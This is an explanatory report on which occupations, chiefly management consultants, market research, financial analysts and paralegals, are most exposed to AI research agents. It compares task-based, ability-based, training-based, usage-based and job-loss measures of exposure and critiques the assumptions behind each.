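# Which Occupations Are Most Exposed to Automation by AI Research Agents

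## What research agents do and what occupational exposure means

An AI research agent is a software system that takes a question, plans a search, reads what it finds, does calculations and returns a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. Google and OpenAI launched such products, both called Deep Research, in December 2024 and February 2025 respectively, and general-purpose agents now do the same work. This kind of work is also a large part of what management consultants, market researchers, financial analysts and paralegals do. Economists, AI companies and consultancies have therefore tried to rank occupations by how much of their work AI could speed up, or already does. They use very different kinds of evidence, and readers often take the word "exposure" to mean far more than the people who compute it intend.

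### One request, from question to report

Suppose a company that makes appointment software for dental practices asks a consultancy how large its market would be in a country where it does not yet sell. A junior consultant might spend several days estimating it.

An agent given the same request first has to define what to count, including which practices, which software, and whether sales are per year or in total. A well-built agent asks the user about anything that would change the answer, such as whether orthodontists belong in the market, and then writes a plan. It searches for a register of licensed practices, a table from the national statistics office, competitors' price pages, and perhaps a trade association's survey. It extracts figures, dates and definitions from each. It can easily make errors at this stage that are hard to notice later. For example, a register may list dentists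 when the agent needs to count practices, or a price page may give a monthly fee when the calculation uses an annual one.

The market-size calculation is short. To use invented figures, if there are 40,000 practices and 60% of them might buy scheduling software at €1,500 a year, the market is €36 million a year. A careful analyst would also estimate it from total software spending. If practices spend €200 million a year on all software and a fifth of that goes on scheduling, the market is €40 million. These estimates are close enough to report, but if they differed by a factor of five, the agent should go back to its sources. The agent then drafts the report and checks that every figure traces to a source and that the summary matches the spreadsheet.

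An agent carries out these steps in a simple loop. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, divides an agent into a model, which proposes the next action, and a "harness", the surrounding software that carries it out. The harness gives the model a text containing the task and the findings so far. The model proposes an action, such as running a search or opening a file, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text. The cycle repeats until there is a product to hand over. The survey treats verification as a separate element, which the agent, the person who asked, or a program can perform. A program can often verify computer code by running tests, but nobody can check a figure like €36 million that way. This difference between software and research work matters for nearly all the evidence about agents.

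Some of what the consultancy sells falls partly or wholly outside the agent's loop. The client's own sales records and discounts would sharpen the price assumption, but an agent can use them only if someone grants it access. Access depends mostly on permissions and contracts, so this could change quickly. The assumption that 60% of practices would buy is harder to improve, because public sources probably don't give that share. A consultant would ring fifteen practice managers and ask what they use now and what they would pay to replace it. An agent can draft the questions and sort the answers, but getting busy strangers to talk frankly is a different kind of work. Finally, the client's board has to believe the estimate enough to spend money on it, which may take several meetings and a partner the chief executive already trusts.

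Xu and colleagues use the term "work persistence" for the degree to which responsibility for work continues after delivery, while other people assess it, approve it or send it back. A market estimate is finished when the agent delivers it, but a consulting engagement usually continues after delivery.

### The occupations and the tasks inside them

In US statistics, most management consultants fall under "management analysts", who study an organisation's problems and recommend changes. Market research analysts estimate demand and study customers and competitors, so the dental request could as easily go to them. Financial and investment analysts value companies and securities, which involves a lot of reading filings and building spreadsheets. Paralegals find, organise and summarise legal material for lawyers, who do some of that research themselves but also advise, negotiate and appear in court.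 Policy and research staff have no single statistical category and are counted as political scientists, economists or social science research assistants, depending on the employer.

To compare such different jobs, researchers need a description of each in the same form. For the United States, they nearly always use O*NET, the Occupational Information Network. The Department of Labor launched it in 1998, according to the National Research Council's review of the system, *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010). O*NET has a framework of several hundred descriptors, covering skills, knowledge, work activities and so on, and a database that applies them to occupations. Its predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, relied on analysts who observed and interviewed workers and then described each occupation in its own terms. Critics objected that this left no common language for describing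 different jobs, according to the National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010).

The O*NET table that matters most for exposure is *Task Statements*. Each row links one occupation to one task, marks the task as "core" or "supplemental", and records how many workers supplied information and when the entry last changed. Management analysts' tasks include gathering and organising information about a problem, which an agent can clearly help with, and also interviewing staff and observing work on site.

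The task approach treats a job as a bundle of tasks, scores each task's exposure to AI, and adds up the scores. Under the rule behind the widely used β score, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. For example, a consultant might spend 40% of the week on desk research, 30% on spreadsheets and slides, 20% on interviews and 10% in client meetings. Desk research scores 1, spreadsheets and slides score 0.5, and the rest score 0. Weighted by time, the consultant's exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55.

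The sum is easy to follow, but it treats tasks as separable, although the consultant who did the interviews probably builds a better spreadsheet because of them. It also gives everyone in an occupation the same score. A first-year analyst who does desk research all week and a partner who spends the week with clients are both management analysts, but their real exposure differs greatly. O*NET does not record hours for each task, so researchers who want weights usually use its ratings of importance or frequency.

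### Exposure, adoption, automation, augmentation and job loss

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks, usually weighted by time or importance, that AI could speed up substantially or that people have been observed using it for. Raters judge theoretical exposure from task descriptions, while researchers infer observed exposure from records of use. Neither is a forecast of what will happen to jobs.

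Adoption is whether people and firms use the tool. A highly exposed occupation may change little if adoption is low. For example, a consultancy may forbid staff to put client data into an outside system, a law firm may worry about liability, or nobody may have set up the software.

A firm that adopts an agent can use it for automation or augmentation. In automation, the AI carries out the task with little human input. For example, the partner asks for the dental estimate and gets it without involving an analyst. In augmentation, the analyst still does the study, and the agent finds sources and checks sums. The same software can be used either way on the same task, so task descriptions alone are not enough to determine which it will be.

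Job loss doesn't follow directly from automation. Suppose an agent cuts the analyst's time on a market study from 40 hours to 20, and the consultancy halves its price. If clients then buy twice as many studies, total analyst hours stay the same. If they buy 50% more, hours fall by a quarter, and if they buy the same number, hours halve. Augmentation can therefore reduce employment, because each analyst completes more work, while automating a task can leave employment unchanged if it frees people for other work that clients want. The effect on jobs depends on demand, which exposure scores don't measure.

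### How long a task agents can complete

A market study takes days, so it matters whether agents can complete work of that length. The best-known measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the human time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It does not measure how long the agent itself works, which is typically several times less than the human time.

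On November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best public models reach a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR needed harder tasks because its older suite was unreliable above 16 hours. In March 2025, when the horizon was about an hour, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) estimated that it had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. The new figure of 27 hours is about three and a half eight-hour days, less than the full working week described in some press accounts, such as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

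The dental study would take a person about as long, but that doesn't mean an agent can now do it, because METR's main tasks come largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. The human times are for someone like a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, so an expert who knows the client would be faster. METR warns that the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it.

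Horizons also vary greatly by kind of work. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The 50% success rate at an agent's horizon is also an average across tasks. METR reports that an agent based on GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer can't tell from the average which of these groups a market study would fall into.

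The November update did include a few tasks that depend on judgement, which are closer to consulting. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them; in another, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful and that the models graded the arguments less well than people did. Performance is still improving, however. Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". There are too few tasks of this sort to estimate a doubling time.

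ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, since many of those for the longest tasks are estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

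Naam (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on work that OpenAI and Google staff gave to agents. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as roughly 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons through a general index of model capability, which may account for part of the gap. But that step seems unlikely to explain all of a gap this large, and a gap in this direction would be expected from METR's own caveats.

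For research-heavy occupations, the rate of change is probably more useful than the 27-hour figure. Doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase in a year. Even if the trend for reports and market studies is much slower, the agents tested in 2025 are now well out of date.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Judgements are the broadest evidence of exposure. People or language models read O*NET's task statements and decide whether AI could speed up each task, which puts every occupation on one scale, including those where hardly anyone uses AI yet. The ratings are informed opinions about potential, and they depend on what software the raters had in mind. Usage records are narrower but more concrete. An AI company classifies its customers' requests and matches them to tasks, so the results reflect real adoption, though only among that company's customers. In these records, a student's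 request for the size of the dental software market looks the same as an analyst's.

Tests measure the quality of agents' work. Experts set professional tasks, agents do them, and graders compare the results with a professional's work or mark them against a list of criteria. Tests can establish whether an agent's market study is good, but they usually leave out the interviews and the client meeting, which are hard to put in a file. In experiments, researchers give an AI tool to some consultants or analysts, ideally chosen at random, and compare their speed and quality with those of others who don't have it. Experiments provide the strongest evidence on augmentation, but only for the tasks and tool studied, and the tool has often changed by the time the results appear.

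Only employment data, such as payrolls, job advertisements and household surveys, provide direct evidence about job loss. They also reflect interest rates, earlier over-hiring and everything else that affects the labour market, so it is hard to attribute a fall to AI. Firms' own reports can reveal changes before official statistics do, such as how many staff use agents, which tasks staff no longer do, and how many graduates a consultancy plans to hire. But consultancies sell advice on AI, so they have an interest in appearing far ahead in using it.

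## Rankings based on judgements of what AI could do

Economists were ranking occupations by how easily machines could take over their work well before chatbots existed. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked experts to label some US occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical classifier on the labels to estimate the probability of computerisation for the rest. Their estimate for market research analysts and marketing specialists was 61%. Employment in that occupation has since grown by 26.9%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, so a high ranking does not rule out growth.

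Later rankings differ mainly in whether the raters look at the abilities a worker needs, the tasks a worker does, or how easily an AI system could learn those tasks.

### Abilities

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans score occupations by the abilities they require, using a method they published in 2018 and developed in 2021. O*NET rates how much each occupation requires each of 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension, deductive reasoning and manual dexterity. Felten, Raj and Seamans link categories of AI to these abilities, measure how far progress in AI has affected each one, and add up the effects over the abilities an occupation requires. A management analyst needs a lot of written comprehension and very little dexterity, so progress in language models should raise the analyst's score a lot and a roofer's hardly at all.

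Ranking occupations by the abilities they require saves effort because nobody has to judge thousands of separate tasks, but it is also coarse. Reading a competitor's annual report and interviewing a client's warehouse manager both require comprehension and reasoning, but an agent can do the reading far more easily.

### Tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks instead. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. They took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O*NET and asked whether a language model could cut the time each one takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Quality counts as unchanged if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Each task gets one of four labels:

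- E0: a model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1: a model such as ChatGPT, used on its own, could halve the time.
- E2: a model alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.
- E3: the same as E2, except that the extra software must handle images. The team merged E3 into E2 for all its analysis.

They then calculated three scores for each occupation. Alpha (α) counts only E1 tasks. Beta (β) adds E2 tasks at half weight. Zeta (ζ) adds them at full weight and is meant as an upper bound.

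The labels came from human raters and GPT-4. The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They mostly labelled generic work activities, often without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to, while GPT-4 labelled every task with its occupation given. The humans and GPT-4 gave the same β label 65.6% of the time, and their scores had a correlation of 0.59. On E1 alone they agreed 80.8% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.22. This is probably because both put only about 15% of tasks in E1, so they would often agree by chance that a task was not E1.

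The contractors knew language models well but not the occupations. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this and say workers in each occupation ought to do the labelling. They also report that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble labelling certain tasks, including two kinds that management consultants do a lot: meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits, and decisions where a rule or norm requires human judgement.

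### A consultant's week, scored

The scores come from one formula:

exposure = sum over tasks of (share of time × task score)

A task scores 1 if it is rated E1, δ if E2 and 0 if E0. The software weight δ is 0 for α, 0.5 for β and 1 for ζ. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical consultant.

| Task | Share of time | Label | δ = 0 | δ = ½ | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research in public sources | 30% | E1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
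| Analysis of client records | 25% | E2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Drafting | 20% | E1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Interviews | 15% | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Presenting | 10% | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure | 100% | | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

An exposure of 0.75 means that three quarters of the week goes on tasks whose time AI could at least halve. In a 40-hour week, that is 30 hours of exposed work and a saving of at least 15 hours. If AI saves exactly 15 hours, the ten hours spent on interviews and presentations rise from 25% of the week to 40%. The middle figure, 0.625, can't be converted into hours this way, because the half weight is only a rough allowance for the cost of building and installing the extra software.

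The difference between 0.50 and 0.75 comes entirely from the client records. Access to them varies, so the right value of δ for this task is close to 0 at one firm and close to 1 at another. Raters who gave an E2 label to searching and reading public sources in 2023 were imagining software that someone might build. Research agents are that software, so a half weight is probably too low for those tasks now.

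The choice of weights also affects the score. Eloundou and colleagues had no data on hours, so they gave tasks that O*NET marks as core twice the weight of supplemental ones. If presenting were supplemental and the other four tasks core, the same consultant with the same labels would have a β of 5/9, or 0.56. The team also tried O*NET's importance ratings and found no significant change in its overall results, but acknowledged that ignoring importance produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

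### What the 2023 ratings found

According to these ratings, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. Exposure rose with pay and education. The average human-rated β was 0.06 for jobs that need almost no preparation, 0.47 for jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree, and 0.43 for jobs that need a master's or more.

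Survey researchers had the highest human-rated β, at 84.4%, followed by writers and authors, interpreters and translators, public relations specialists, and animal scientists. Mathematicians and blockchain engineers topped GPT-4's list. On the upper bound, human raters considered every task of financial quantitative analysts exposed. GPT-4 gave the maximum score to 86 occupations, including accountants and climate change policy analysts, so its upper-bound ranking is of little help in deciding which occupation is most exposed.

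The human and GPT-4 ratings are hard to reconcile on market research. Human raters gave survey researchers an α of 75%, meaning a chatbot alone could halve the time for three quarters of their tasks. Market research analysts do similar work, designing surveys and interpreting the results, but *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) re-aggregated GPT-4's labels and found an α of 0 for them. GPT-4 rated none of their tasks as ones where a chatbot alone could halve the time, so their β can't be above 0.5. The difference between the two jobs can't explain much of this gap. The ratings also varied most for search marketing strategists, investment fund managers and financial managers, among others, so this method seems least certain for analytical business jobs.

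Eloundou and colleagues compared β with earlier rankings in a regression. Once they controlled for the other measures, Felten's score was mostly unrelated to β. They suggest this is because Felten's score rates the abilities a job requires, while β adds up its tasks.

These results are out of date. The rubric referred to the models in ChatGPT at the time of labelling, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, and the paper's final revision is from August 2023, more than a year before the first research agents went on sale. The team found that occupations relying on critical thinking were less exposed, which fairly describes early-2023 models but is a poor guide to current ones. Eisfeldt and colleagues published another measure in 2023. Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, classes it with Felten's as theoretical exposure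 and uses records of actual use instead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since added exposure to official statistics with its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

### Tasks that AI could learn through practice

Unlike Eloundou's team, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink ask which tasks AI developers could train a model to do. Much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward when it succeeds. This needs a practice environment and a way to score each attempt, which are easier to create for some tasks than for others.

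They start by dropping physical tasks. An AI annotator, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, reads each of 17,951 O*NET task statements and decides whether the task requires a body. If it does, it scores 0, which happens to 43.9% of tasks. The annotator gives every other task eight marks from 1 to 10, with 10 the most favourable for training. The marks cover how objectively someone can verify the result, how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting, how much of the relevant information is available in digital form, how similar one instance is to the next, how few decisions depend on earlier ones, how quickly feedback arrives, how easily software can operate the tools, and whether the task leaves a product that someone can grade. The index for a task is

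(average mark − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by O*NET's importance ratings.

For example, suppose an annotator scored the dental software estimate 4 for verification, 6 for simulation, 5 for available information, 3 for similarity, 4 for decision depth, 5 for feedback, 8 for tools and 8 for a gradable product. These invented scores average 5.375, which gives an index of 48.6. Phoning practice managers to ask what they would pay might average 3, which gives an index of 22.2.

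Market research analysts score between 44 and 54. Business and financial occupations, the group that includes management and financial analysts, average 50.4, behind computing (56.1) and office support (53.2). These scores are well above the average for all occupations (29.0) but close to the average for digital tasks across all occupations (52.0). Analysts therefore rank high mainly because their work is not physical, and there is little sign that training a model on it is unusually easy. Data entry keyers (76.1), proofreaders and payroll clerks, whose work follows rules that a program can check, score highest.

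The training index and β both separate desk jobs from manual work, but they disagree about which desk jobs are most exposed. Across all occupations, the correlation between them is 0.912. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out the physical tasks, it fell to 0.379, and to −0.102 against the human-rated β. The occupations that β rates high and the training index rates low are mostly in research, engineering and writing, where a model saves time but its output is hard to verify.

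The formula averages the eight marks, so a strong mark on one can make up for a weak mark on another. A task whose result nobody could verify, but which was otherwise ideal, would get 1 for verification and 10 for everything else, giving it an index of 87.5. Yet it is hard to see how anyone would train a model on such a task, since there would be nothing to reward. Extreme cases are probably rare, because the marks tend to rise and fall together, but the index is still likely to be too high for open-ended research.

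Earlier research found that language models often disagree about the labels when they apply Eloundou's rubric, so Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the exercise with two other models. The occupation scores correlated at 0.965 or more. That shows the ranking doesn't depend on which model applies the rubric, but not that the rubric is right. The instructions also tell the annotator to allow for methods that are plausible within five years, so the index is partly a forecast.

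The reported index is also highest for mid-career workers (42.9), compared with 37.0 for entry-level staff and 34.2 for executives. But each position takes its occupation's score, so these figures compare occupations and can't distinguish junior from senior staff within the same occupation.

### Whole workflows

Gupta and Kumar (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* that all task-based scores miss agents' new ability to coordinate tasks. Rating a paralegal's tasks one by one might show that 80% are exposed, but the job could still look safe because someone has to decide which clause to research first, put the results together and know when to ask the partner. An agent that receives the goal, finds the cases, drafts the memo and checks the citations does that coordination itself. If so, a firm might drop the role and keep a few people to handle exceptions.

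This is a good argument, and it is close to the reason for asking about research agents at all. The index that Gupta and Kumar build on it is less convincing. For each task they multiply four numbers between 0 and 1 and then add up the results over the occupation:

exposure = sum over tasks of (importance × AI capability × workflow coverage × adoption)

Capability comes mostly from the 52 O*NET abilities, much as in Felten's method, with values such as 0.95 for written comprehension and 0.10 for manual dexterity. Coverage starts at 1 and falls when certain keywords appear in the task description, for instance by 25% for "negotiate" and 30% for "certify". Gupta and Kumar assume that adoption follows an S-shaped curve in each of five US regions, with the San Francisco Bay Area first and New York last.

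Gupta and Kumar's index covers 236 occupations in six groups, including financial and business jobs, legal jobs and sales. In the Bay Area, market research analysts score 0.31 in 2025, 0.43 in 2027 and 0.47 in 2030, tying with credit analysts and judges for first place. Management analysts and financial analysts are not among the top 20, but they may score only slightly lower, since the twentieth occupation scores 0.42 in 2027. Gupta and Kumar note that judges have constitutional protection, which the index ignores. The judges' rank also suggests that a score based on abilities can't distinguish reading a case file from deciding the case.

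The market research scores are based on an assumed Bay Area adoption rate of about 60% in 2025, 84% in 2027 and 91% in 2030. Dividing each year's score by that year's adoption rate gives 0.51 every time, so the rise in the score from 0.31 to 0.47 comes entirely from the adoption curve. With the New York curve, the same occupation would score about 0.26 in 2027.

The 0.51 also explains why no occupation reaches Gupta and Kumar's threshold for high risk, 0.65. They attribute this to the exceptions, regulation and personal contact that remain in every job. But credit analysts, who are tied for the highest score, receive no keyword deductions and would still score only about 0.51 if adoption were 100%. The capability values put the threshold out of reach, so they built in the conclusion that risk will be widespread but moderate.

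The formula also does little to represent an agent that carries a job through from beginning to end. Coverage can only lower a score, so the score doesn't rise when an agent can do several linked tasks in a row. Coverage rarely lowers a score either, since the keywords affect only 13.8% of tasks. When Gupta and Kumar tried a longer list that included words such as "consult", "confer" and "advise", the share rose to 25%. The published version leaves these words out, so it probably makes consultants' work look easier to hand over than it is. Coverage is close to 1 for most desk jobs, so the index largely reflects the ability score, and it has a rank correlation of 0.84 with Felten's.

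To their credit, Gupta and Kumar tested their assumptions and published the unfavorable results. The share of Bay Area occupations above their moderate-risk threshold in 2027 is 2.5% with slow adoption, 70.8% in their baseline and 87.3% with fast adoption. The baseline growth rate is about six times the rate they get by fitting a curve to job advertisements that mention AI, although those advertisements measure demand for AI workers more than use of agents. They also checked whether high-scoring occupations had lost jobs between May 2023 and May 2024, and found essentially no relationship (a rank correlation of −0.04). They think this period was too early for an effect. Unless a later test supports it, the index is a scenario whose dates depend on an adoption rate that nobody has measured.

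### From exposure to lost jobs

Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University's Fletcher School, goes further and estimates job losses. Its *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026) projects that 9.3 million of 151 million US jobs are at risk over the next two to five years, with a range of 2.7 to 19.5 million depending on how fast firms adopt AI. The 9.3 million jobs pay a total of $757 billion a year.

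The publication contains two measures that are easy to confuse. One, the exposure score, is a weighted average of Eloundou's ratings, Felten's ratings and older ratings that Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues made for machine learning in general. Web designers score highest, at 100, and financial risk specialists are sixth, at 96.7. Neither management analysts nor market research analysts are in the top 20.

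The projection of job losses doesn't use that score. Digital Planet calculates it in these steps:

1. Records of what people ask Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do show how heavily they use AI for each kind of work, relative to how common that work is in the economy.
2. The team assumes that AI has already automated 25% of the most affected kind of work, and scales everything else to match.
3. It moves every task forward by the same distance along an S-shaped curve. A task that is 1% automated today ends up 60% automated, one at 10% reaches 94%, and one at 25% reaches 98%.
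4. It reduces the amount of each task accordingly, and works out how much work the occupation has lost and whether the remaining work needs more or less expertise.
5. It converts those two changes into a change in employment, with coefficients that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson estimated from recent decades.
6. It reduces the loss for physical jobs, and multiplies the jobs lost by median pay.

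The third step matters most. It treats a task that people barely use AI for today as mostly automated, and occupations then differ only in whether AI use is small or practically nil. The distance along the curve is a choice and, according to the methodology, has no fixed conversion into years, so nothing in the calculation supports the headline's two-to-five-year horizon. The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* nevertheless presents the results as a measure of "actual vulnerability to job loss". The coefficients in the fifth step describe occupations that changed over decades, and applying them to a loss of most tasks within a few years is a long extrapolation.

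The projection also leaves out jobs that AI creates, on the grounds that the evidence is still too thin. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a framework for 921 occupations, starts from nearly the opposite position, that AI may be able to do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating it, because customers want a person, an institution needs someone to be accountable, or lower prices raise demand. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that view, but the last reason rests on the same arithmetic as the example of the consultancy that halves its price and sells twice as many studies.

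### Share of the job and total pay at stake

The three newer indices place the analyst occupations as follows. Where there is no score for an occupation, the table gives the nearest group.

| Index | Management analysts | Market research analysts | Financial analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink: ease of training, 0 to 100 | Business and financial group: 50.4 | Between 44 and 54 | Business and financial group: 50.4 |
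| Gupta and Kumar: exposure to agents, Bay Area, 2027, 0 to 1 | Outside the top 20, so 0.42 or less | 0.43, joint first | Outside the top 20, so 0.42 or less |
| Digital Planet: projected losses | Among the three largest losses of total pay | 35% of jobs, and among the three largest losses of total pay | Finance and insurance sector: 16.5% of jobs |

Search Engine Journal's *New AI Jobs Index Ranks 784 Occupations By Loss Risk* gives a figure of 35% for market research analysts, a category that includes marketing specialists. That is well below the 57% that Digital Planet projects for writers and authors, but far above the average of about 6%.

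Management analysts are prominent in accounts of this projection for a different reason. Along with software developers and market research analysts, they are projected to lose the most total pay, which is the number of workers multiplied by the share of jobs lost and by median pay. An occupation can rank near the top of that list with only moderate risk per worker. For example, using invented figures, if 50,000 writers earn $70,000 each and 57% of their jobs go, the loss is about $2 billion a year. If 900,000 consultants earn $100,000 each and 25% of their jobs go, the loss is $22.5 billion a year, although each consultant's risk is less than half of each writer's. The total is useful to a government estimating how much tax revenue is at stake, while a graduate choosing between the two careers needs the percentage.

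Digital Planet also compares the share of jobs each industry would lose with the share of pay it would lose. Professional, scientific and technical services, which includes consulting, would lose 15.6% of its jobs and 14.7% of its pay. Finance and insurance would lose 16.5% of its jobs and 14.6% of its pay. Digital Planet interprets a smaller loss of pay as a sign that the losses fall on an industry's lower-paid workers, such as administrative and entry-level staff. But it calculates lost pay using median pay and, wherever possible, total pay using mean pay, which is usually higher. If median pay were $100,000 and mean pay $110,000, an industry that lost 15% of the jobs in every occupation would appear to lose only 13.6% of its pay. This mismatch could explain the whole gap in both industries, so the gaps are weak evidence that junior consultants or bankers would lose more than senior ones.

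## Rankings based on how people use AI

Unlike most rankings of AI's potential, Digital Planet's projection used records of what people ask Claude and Copilot to do. Anthropic and Microsoft, which run those systems, have each used their records to score occupations. A record shows that somebody tried AI on a task, but not whether the result was good.

### From a conversation to an occupation

Suppose someone asks Claude for the size of the dental software market. Anthropic generally doesn't know the user's job, so an automated classifier matches the anonymised conversation to the closest task statement in O*NET. Here that might be gathering data on competitors and analysing their prices and sales, which is a task of market research analysts. The conversation then counts as use of AI for that occupation's work, whatever the user's job.

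Published descriptions differ on how Anthropic matches conversations to tasks. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes a program that converts conversations and task statements into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and chooses the nearest task. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Microsoft's scores, calls the method hierarchical classification, which suggests that the program picks a broad category first and then narrows it down. If each conversation gets only one task, the records understate what research agents do, because an agent may search, calculate and draft a report in a single session, which O*NET would list as several tasks.

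Requests that companies' software sends to Claude through Anthropic's API go through the same matching. For example, a retailer's system might send Claude thousands of customer complaints a day. This kind of use is usually automation, since nobody is chatting with the model.

In Anthropic's first mapping, from 2025, 37.2% of Claude conversations related to computing and mathematical occupations and 5.9% to business and financial ones. These are shares of Claude's traffic, so they don't measure how much of an analyst's job AI covers.

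### Anthropic's observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, try to measure that coverage with Claude data from August and November 2025. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, spell out the rule for each task:

- Coverage is 0 if the task accounts for less than 0.0025% of Claude's traffic (100 queries), or if its β is below 0.5.
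- Otherwise, coverage = 0.5 + 0.5 × the automated share of its use.

Only work-related use counts. An occupation's observed exposure is the average coverage of its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

If 60% of Claude's use for public research and 40% of its use for drafting is automated, those two tasks of the hypothetical consultant from the previous section have coverage of 0.8 and 0.7. Interviews and presentations have a β of 0, so they score 0 regardless of use. If too few people use Claude to analyse client records for that task to count, the consultant's observed exposure is 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.38. If a few more queries took that task over the threshold, with no automated use at all, its coverage would rise from 0 to 0.5 and the consultant's score to about 0.51. Further queries of the same kind would not change the score.

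The same score can also describe very different situations for the worker, because 50% could mean that people use Claude as an assistant for every task in a job, or that Claude does half the job with little human input.

CBS News, in *Anthropic is tracking which jobs are most exposed to AI*, lists the ten highest scores:

| Occupation | Observed exposure |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 75% |
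| Customer service representatives | 70% |
| Data entry keyers | 67% |
| Medical record specialists | 67% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 65% |
| Sales representatives | 63% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 57% |
| Software quality assurance analysts | 52% |
| Information security analysts | 49% |
| Computer user support specialists | 47% |

Two research-heavy occupations are in the top seven. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used other language models to produce theoretical ratings, and both occupations also score high on those. GPT-4's 2023 labels put market research analysts' β at 0.5 or below, but their observed exposure is now higher than that.

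Management analysts are not in the top ten, so their score is 47% or lower. Lawyers and paralegals are also missing. It seems odd that management analysts would score well below market researchers, since they do much of the same desk work. Part of the gap is probably real, because management analysts spend more time interviewing staff and observing work on site, but part may come from how the classifier assigns requests to occupations.

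### The gap between use and potential

Observed exposure is far below theoretical exposure in almost every field. In computing and mathematical occupations, observed exposure is 33% and theoretical exposure is 94%. Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) gives theoretical figures of 94.3% for business and finance, 91.3% for management and 89% for legal work. 30% of US workers are in occupations with no observed exposure, including cooks and motorcycle mechanics.

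Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checks slow adoption. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do it.

Some of the gap comes from how the two figures are calculated. Observed exposure gives assistance only half weight, while the theoretical figure almost certainly counts tasks that need extra software in full. GPT-4 classified only about 15% of all tasks as ones a model can speed up without such software, so 94% would otherwise be very hard to reach. If programmers and statisticians used Claude for every feasible task, but only as an assistant, they would score 47%. A score of 33% therefore means that covered tasks take up between 33% and 66% of working time. For market research analysts, the range is 65% to 100%.

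The rule that β must be at least 0.5 creates a different problem. Observed exposure is supposed to test theory against practice, but a task that raters dismissed in 2023 scores 0 however often people use Claude for it. About 44% of tasks fail this rule, and they account for only 3% of Claude's use. This is good evidence that the raters were broadly right, at least about how people use Claude. But if that 3% were spread evenly, it could put up to 1,200 tasks over the usage threshold.

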